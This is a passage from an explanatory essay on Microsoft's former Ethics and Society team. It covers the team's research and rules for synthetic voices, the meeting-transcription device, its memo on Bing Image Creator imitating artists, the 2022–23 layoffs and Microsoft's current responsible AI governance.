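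Lo told Brown Alumni Magazine that her team also worried that the technology might spread misinformation, and that a world full of synthetic voices might undermine people's trust in real ones.

The team did research with three groups. It interviewed voice actors because the service could take away their work, and wrote guidelines on how open companies had to be with them. Microsoft added these guidelines to its terms and conditions. The team also talked to people with speech impairments, who could benefit greatly from a synthetic voice, and wrote separate guidelines on serving them. It ran several studies on what listeners need to be told to avoid feeling deceived.

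Sethumadhavan decided against making the voice sound more like a machine to avoid deceiving listeners, because a poor synthetic voice can be disturbing. Her team preferred a realistic voice with clear disclosure that it was artificial, but didn't think disclosure was always enough. People tend to assume that a system with a human-sounding voice is very capable, so someone who calls 911 in an emergency might trust an automated agent too much even after learning that it is artificial. The team's guidelines advised against realistic voices in such situations.

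Microsoft offered the service only to companies it had vetted, which had to confirm that they had the voice actor's written, informed consent. One company asked to recreate the voices of dead people. Lo's team decided against it because the dead could not have known that anyone could one day recreate their voices, so they had never clearly consented. By this account, the team decided what a customer could do, as well as giving advice. Lo, who sometimes asked herself "Who am I to answer this question?", was not entirely comfortable with that role.

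Wright (2021), in *Digital speech gets neural overhaul*, reported that the service became generally available in February 2021, though customers still needed Microsoft's approval. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Are you talking to me?*, the voice actor also had to record a statement acknowledging that the customer was making a synthetic voice. Software then compared the statement with the training recordings to check that both came from the same person.

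Microsoft did not mention Ethics and Society in the announcement. Eric Boyd, who ran the Azure AI platform, said that "we" had done studies and talked to the voice acting industry and to ethicists. Sarah Bird of Cognitive Services explained the safeguards. It is therefore unclear how much credit Lane's team deserves. Sethumadhavan had described the vetting, the guidelines for voice actors and the disclosure research about three months before the announcement, so she wasn't claiming credit after the fact. But neither she nor Lo mentioned the software check, which may have been someone else's idea. Most likely, the team did much of the research behind the rules and other groups helped turn them into contracts and code.

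### The rules for synthetic voices now

Microsoft has kept the main restrictions and tightened some. The table compares the rules of 2020–21 with those in Microsoft's documentation from 2025 and 2026, where the service often appears as "custom voice".

| Subject | 2020–21 | 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | Companies that Microsoft had vetted and approved | Only customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team, and only for approved uses (Microsoft) |
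| Recordings | 500 to 1,000 utterances | At least 300 utterances (Microsoft) |
| Consent | Written consent and, by February 2021, a recorded statement | A recorded statement, which must match the voice in the training recordings |
| Disclosure | A contract term requiring customers to make clear that the voice is synthetic | A similar duty in the code of conduct for all Microsoft's business AI services (Microsoft) |
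| Impersonation | Case-by-case review, including the refusal to recreate dead people's voices | A ban on impersonating anyone without consent, and on simulating politicians or officials even with it |

The access rule was still in force in late May 2026. In *Custom Avatar*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Amrutha M (2026) asked about access to a related service for synthetic talking figures. A Microsoft moderator replied that custom neural voice, too, was open only to customers with an account team, and only for uses Microsoft had approved.

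The consent rule is the easiest to enforce. According to Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project*, a customer can't train the voice without a recording in which the speaker names themselves and the company that will use it. Disclosure depends much more on customers' honesty, because a company could pass every check and then not tell its callers that the voice is synthetic. Microsoft can withdraw access from a customer that breaks the rules only if it finds out about the violation.

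The consent step also makes it hard to recreate a dead person's voice. Kaushish (2025), in *Custom Neural Voice*, wrote on the support forum that her organisation had full rights to a dead author's voice but could not proceed because the software required the author's consent. Another user suggested submitting documents from the author's estate, but that user wasn't marked as Microsoft staff, so it isn't clear whether the company makes such exceptions. This case is harder than the one Lo described because an estate may have a legal right to the voice. But the author still never agreed to the use of his voice, and lack of consent was the team's reason for refusing in Lo's case.

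Voice actors got less protection for their income. Microsoft's advice to customers requires them to get the actor's explicit consent and explain the risks, but it has "no recommendations on contracts" and leaves the terms to the two parties. An actor can refuse to have her voice copied, but these rules don't ensure that she earns more from a synthetic voice that might replace her in later jobs.

The access review matters more now because copying a voice takes much less audio. Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 2 Model Card* describes a model that can copy a voice from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds, which is far easier to obtain than 500 utterances. Customers must pass the same access review as for Custom Neural Voice before they can clone voices with it.

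### The meeting-room device

In the second, earlier case, Microsoft showed a device in 2018 that recognised who was in a meeting and transcribed what they said. Lane told TWIML AI that as a manager she loved the idea of a device that would capture action items. But her team wondered how it would affect different people, including introverts, women and minorities, and interviewed people about it.

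The interviews suggested that recording a meeting changes how people behave, and affects women, minorities and junior staff more than others. Some might talk less, especially with a manager in the room. Lane said this agreed with well-established research. She gave no figures, and she wasn't sure whether the change would make a meeting better or worse.

Her team recommended designing the device with privacy first and making people feel able to opt in. It did not propose fixed rules, because meetings have different purposes. Who said what hardly matters in a brainstorming session, but a group about to ship a product may need a record of who promised to do what. The host, Sam Charrington, said his first instinct would have been to hide the device so it wouldn't affect anyone's behaviour. Lane disagreed, saying this would create many other problems.

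Opting in may not solve the problem that came up in the interviews. A junior employee who is afraid to speak freely in front of her manager may also be afraid to be the only person who asks for the device to be turned off. Asking people privately before the meeting would help, as would recording action items without names. Lane did not say whether her team's alternatives included either of these, or which alternatives the product team adopted. The case is good evidence of how the team worked, but it doesn't show that the product changed.

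### The Bing Image Creator memo

By 2022 the team was studying the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products. One of these was Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. Platformer obtained details of a memo the team wrote about Image Creator that year.

The team had found in testing that entering only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". It thought that few artists had probably agreed to the use of their work as training data. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they created. The team argued that if a system reproduced someone's work, it was ethically suspect to tell the user that they owned the result.

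In the memo, the team argued partly on business grounds, warning that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand and that the risk was serious enough to address before that happened. Its proposals included blocking living artists' names in prompts and creating a marketplace that would show an artist's work for sale when someone searched for their name.

Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI team. Both statements could be true if Microsoft made some other change. But the company didn't say what it had changed, so it is unclear whether the change dealt with the team's main concern.

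The team probably had more success with voices than with images partly because of how each product works. Someone has to record hundreds of sentences for a custom voice, which gives Microsoft a natural point to ask for consent. The artists had no such role in Bing Image Creator, since DALL-E could already imitate them. Microsoft could also vet the companies that wanted a synthetic voice, but vetting everyone who wanted to make a picture would have defeated the purpose of a tool for the general public.

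These differences don't fully explain the outcome, because blocking a list of names would have been much easier than vetting every user. People could still have described a style without naming the artist, but the block would have stopped the simple prompts the team had tested. The pressure to release OpenAI's models quickly may also have contributed, though nobody has said this was why Microsoft turned the proposal down.

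Microsoft now builds some of its own image models, including one used in Bing Image Creator. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) includes a case study of their safety, which lists the models' key risks as explicit violence, nudity and child safety, but not the imitation of living artists. Microsoft may still restrict such imitation elsewhere in the product.

### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

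In October 2022, the month Bing Image Creator launched, Microsoft cut Ethics and Society to about seven people and transferred most of the others within the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president of AI, explained the decision to the team in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models "into customers hands at a very high speed", and that much of the team would move elsewhere as a result.

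One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always cared about Microsoft's effects on society and that the negative ones were significant. He refused because "the pressures remain the same". He also said that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, with more of the work moving into individual product teams.

The remaining members found it hard to carry out their plans with so few people. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, as part of layoffs of 10,000 employees across the company. Members told Platformer that they had generally tried to support product development, but that leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as Microsoft raced to ship AI tools before its rivals. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2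 billion a year.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave a different explanation about two months later. Writing for Microsoft, she said the company had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service and had moved Ethics and Society's specialists into user research and design teams. It had then made "the hard decision to wind down the remainder". She argued that no single team or discipline could meet the company's goals, and said Microsoft had learned from its work on privacy, security and accessibility to spread responsibility across the company.

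Montgomery gave both explanations in the same meeting, so they are not really alternatives. But he presented speed as the reason for the change and the move into product teams as the form it would take. The recording is also better evidence of motive than Crampton's essay, because he was speaking privately to his own staff and she was responding to bad publicity.

Crampton may still be right about the structure, because a specialist inside a product team can raise a problem on the first day, whereas Lo's group sometimes arrived after months of work. But the specialist may report to a manager whose deadline she is threatening, and she no longer has a group of colleagues to support her. Lane had argued for both a dedicated engineering team and a corporate committee, and Microsoft kept only the committee.

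Crampton's reasoning explains the final cut less well, because if ethics specialists are more useful inside product teams, Microsoft could have moved the last seven there too. Crampton did not say why it let them go. Microsoft may have wanted to save money, given the size of the layoffs, but seven salaries would have made very little difference to such a large company.

### What the headcount shows

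Crampton wrote in her essay that 129 people worked full-time on responsible AI. She put the total at nearly 350 by including people who had responsible AI as a core part of their jobs, and said the number had grown since 2017.

These figures show that Microsoft had not abandoned responsible AI. The seven people it laid off equalled only about 5% of the full-time total of 129. But that comparison understates the change, because the team had once had about 30 members, equivalent to nearly a quarter of that total. Crampton gave no earlier total, so it is unclear how fast the workforce had grown or whether it grew while the team was shrinking.

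More importantly, her count covers policy, engineering, research, sales and other functions. Explaining the rules to customers may be valuable, but it is different work from interviewing voice actors and redesigning a product in response. The total could have risen while the number of people doing that kind of design work fell. The headcount also doesn't show whether any of these people could delay a launch, which was the issue in the Bing Image Creator case.

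### How Microsoft organises the work now

Microsoft has continued to spread the work across the company. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) sets out the structure, and the 2026 edition describes much the same one. The Office of Responsible AI and the champions still have much the same roles as in 2021, but they now work with a chain of executives and managers:

- The Responsible AI Council, led by Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, meets quarterly to oversee the programme.
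- Corporate vice-presidents sit on the council and answer for how their own groups follow the rules.
- Division leads run the work in each part of the company.

Montgomery had named Scott as a source of the pressure to move fast. Scott's presence on the council could give it real power, since he can tell engineers to wait. But it also means that one of the people responsible for judging whether Microsoft is moving too quickly has strong reasons to want speed.

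The current system handles far more products than a team of 30 could. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, about ten every working day, and carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. To manage the volume, employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes governance as "more tightly integrated with engineering workflows".

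A short questionnaire can't replace months of research with affected people, but some products still get closer attention. For Copilot Health, which answers users' medical questions, Microsoft had members of the public and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries assess the product. It also involved its disability and accessibility specialists early and sought feedback from people of different socio-economic backgrounds. In May 2026 it released the service only to selected American adults, to match the group that took part in the research. This resembles what Ethics and Society did, and it supports Crampton's claim that the work can continue without a separate team. But Microsoft chose the example for its own report, and few of the other 2,500 products are likely to have had as much research.
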